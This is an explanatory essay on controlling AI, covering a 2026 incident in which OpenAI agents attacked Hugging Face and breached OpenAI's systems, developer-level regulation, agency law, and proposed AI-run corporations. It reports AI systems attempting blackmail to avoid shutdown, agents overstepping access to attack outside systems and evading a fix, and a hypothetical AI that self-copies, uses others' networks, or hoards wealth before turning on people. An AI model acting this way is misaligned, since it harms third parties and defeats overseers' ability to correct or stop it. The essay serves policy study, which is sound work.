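Developers can inspect every number inside an AI model to try to work out what it is doing, whereas nobody can look inside a manager's head to check whether she is lying. But the numbers are hard to understand, and access to them is of little use without that understanding. Kolt wrote in 2025 that research on interpreting them was still at an early stage and concentrated on models much smaller than those that companies sell.

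A government that closes a large company may put thousands of innocent people out of work, as the collapse of Arthur Andersen did. A developer can in principle stop every copy of an AI on its own computers without laying anyone off. But switching the AI off could do serious harm if a hospital or power network depends on it. The AI might also resist. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down, though only under particular conditions.

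A developer also has to notice the problem. In July 2026, roughly 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, according to a METR investigation described in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Tom's Hardware dates the attack to the weekend of July 11. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI didn't realise its own agents were responsible until July 20, about nine days later. Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by then.

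OpenAI later stopped some of its work. In August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported another pause, which OpenAI said would last until it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Developers can therefore stop even when they are competing.

But a pause helps only if the developer uses it to fix the problem. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training over an earlier problem in the same month and resumed when it thought it had fixed the cause. Two days later, the agents found another way to do much the same thing. OpenAI also chose to pause on its own, so the pauses are weak evidence that a government could stop a developer that wanted to continue.

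### The company behind the AI

The most powerful AI systems belong to large corporations, so society has to control those corporations as well as rely on them to control their AI. If the supermarket in the earlier example used an AI to record the temperature of its chicken, voters would depend on the AI and the company that built it, in addition to the legislature, the inspector, the board and the manager.

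The Hugging Face incident involved both problems. OpenAI concluded that it was as much a failure of **alignment** (making an AI's aims match those of the people responsible for it) as of security. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. A regulator that relied on OpenAI to report dangerous behaviour could not have learned about it until OpenAI did.

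OpenAI and two independent research firms published reports in August, after the investigation, but Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

Each problem can make the other worse. A developer may release a system it doesn't understand because a competitor is about to release one, and it can lobby against rules that would slow it down. If it then replaces many of its staff with AI, fewer people will be able to report what the company is doing. On the other hand, the law can act against a corporation and imprison its executives, even though it can't imprison an AI. Executives who expect to be blamed for what their AI does have a reason to control it.

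### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Several proposed AI laws, including the FRONTIER Act, would determine which developers they cover by the number of calculations used to train a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that this is the wrong measure. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was better at mathematics and programming than many larger ones. Its training almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10^26 calculations, because much of its ability came from spending longer on each question after training.

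It is also hard to define which calculations count toward the threshold. Regulators would have to decide whether to include those wasted when a training run fails and the developer restarts from a saved version, and those another AI used to write the training material. Regulators could settle these questions, but developers would have a reason to look for interpretations that kept them just below the threshold.

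If a law instead applied only to models with dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to look for such abilities, since finding one would bring the model under the law. General Motors had a similar incentive because its duty to report a defect began only after senior managers decided that the defect affected safety.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating each AI company as a whole. For example, a law could cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year researching and developing advanced, general-purpose AI. Small companies would be exempt, and regulators would have to follow only a handful of large ones.

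Regulators could then look at dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a secret method from thieves, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also own two models that are fairly harmless separately but dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks, because a bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail, whereas a medicine doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

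They leave open what the developers should have to do. The mildest rules would require developers to disclose important risks and tests, while the strictest would resemble the supervision of nuclear power stations, with constant inspections and operating licences.

One objection is that developers could split themselves up. A company that spends $1.2 billion a year might become two that spend $600 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that a split would be easy to notice in an industry with so few large developers.

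A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers that spend far less than $1 billion. If a small company can build a model that helps people make biological weapons, a law that covers only large companies won't stop it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no good answer to this. They would still regulate the largest developers, because the newest dangers will probably appear there first, and they recommend spending heavily on protecting essential services from misuse of AI.

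### Borrowing rules from the law of agency

Kolt starts from the relationship between the AI and its user. He uses agency law as a guide to AI agents. Courts have developed this law over centuries to decide what happens when one person acts on behalf of another. He doesn't claim that an AI is already an agent in the legal sense.

**Example: a million dollars from a web shop**

Suppose a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to turn that into $1 million by selling goods online. The user doesn't say whether the agent may buy from suppliers that pollute, charge some customers more than others, or hire another AI to help. A human agent who was unsure would usually be expected to stay within what her client had authorised, avoid conflicts of interest, and get permission before delegating the work. Kolt thinks designers and legislators could adapt these duties for AI agents, although an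 AI that asked for permission at every step would save its user little time.

Agency law can also make an employer pay for harm to other people if she was careless in choosing, training or supervising the person who caused it. A similar rule could make developers and users pay if they were careless in designing, choosing or supervising an AI agent. This would give them a reason to keep records, test the agent properly and monitor it.

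The main objection is that agency law could reward people for losing control. The less control an employer has over an agent, the less likely a court is to hold the employer responsible for what the agent does. If courts applied this to AI, a company could reduce its liability by making its AI more independent and supervising it less.

Kolt would avoid this by asking who was best able to prevent the harm and who has the money to put it right. That will often be the developer, because it knows the test results and can change the design. But agency law also limits liability to foreseeable harm, and a developer could argue, perhaps truthfully, that nobody could have predicted what its AI would do. Kolt doubts that this limit suits AI agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict.

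### Giving AI agents a corporation of their own

Before a court can apply any of these rules, it has to know which AI caused the harm. Arbel and colleagues imagine someone whose AI offers to speed up his home internet. He accepts, and the AI makes 17 copies of itself, which consult several other companies' systems. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his home has been using other people's networks without permission, including a defence contractor's. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and the others claim they followed instructions.

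Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "Algorithmic Corporation" or **A-corp**, which people would own and AI agents would run. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, sign contracts and be sued. Its legally binding actions would need a digital certificate, which others could check against a public register. A certificate might let an AI spend $100, for example, but not $10,000.

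Voluntary registration would not be enough, because fraudsters would not register, and pedestrians can't check an AI driver's certificate before a car it is driving hits them. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require registration for AI agents that take significant actions in public. Businesses would have to check the certificates of the AI agents they dealt with, much as banks have to check the identity of their customers.

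The register would connect each A-corp to its human owners, who might be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. The A-corp's own property is meant to influence the AIs directly. A competent AI that needs computing power to reach its goals has a reason to avoid a fine that would leave it with less, even if it doesn't fear the fine. It also has a reason to keep the certificate away from other AIs that might waste the A-corp's money or break the law.

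This answers part of Kolt's concern about punishment, but it brings back Coffee's deterrence trap, because an A-corp can't pay a fine larger than its assets. The law could require A-corps to hold more money or buy insurance, but no amount of money would make up for a disaster that killed millions of people.

Critics might also object that owning property would help a dangerous AI, which could obey the law while it grew rich for years and then turn against people once it was powerful enough. Arbel and colleagues reply that an AI with bad aims would look for resources anyway, and that governments could watch and confiscate an A-corp's property more easily than hidden wealth. Other A-corps that profited from trade would also have a reason to oppose a dangerous one. But confiscation would work only if the authorities recognised the danger while they were still strong enough to seize the property.

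Even law-abiding A-corps could end up owning much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues argue that the profits from AI will go somewhere in any case, and that people could tax A-corps, share out the money, and vote to keep AI out of critical industries. A-corps would not be able to vote against such laws, but ordinary corporations influence how much tax they pay without being able to vote.
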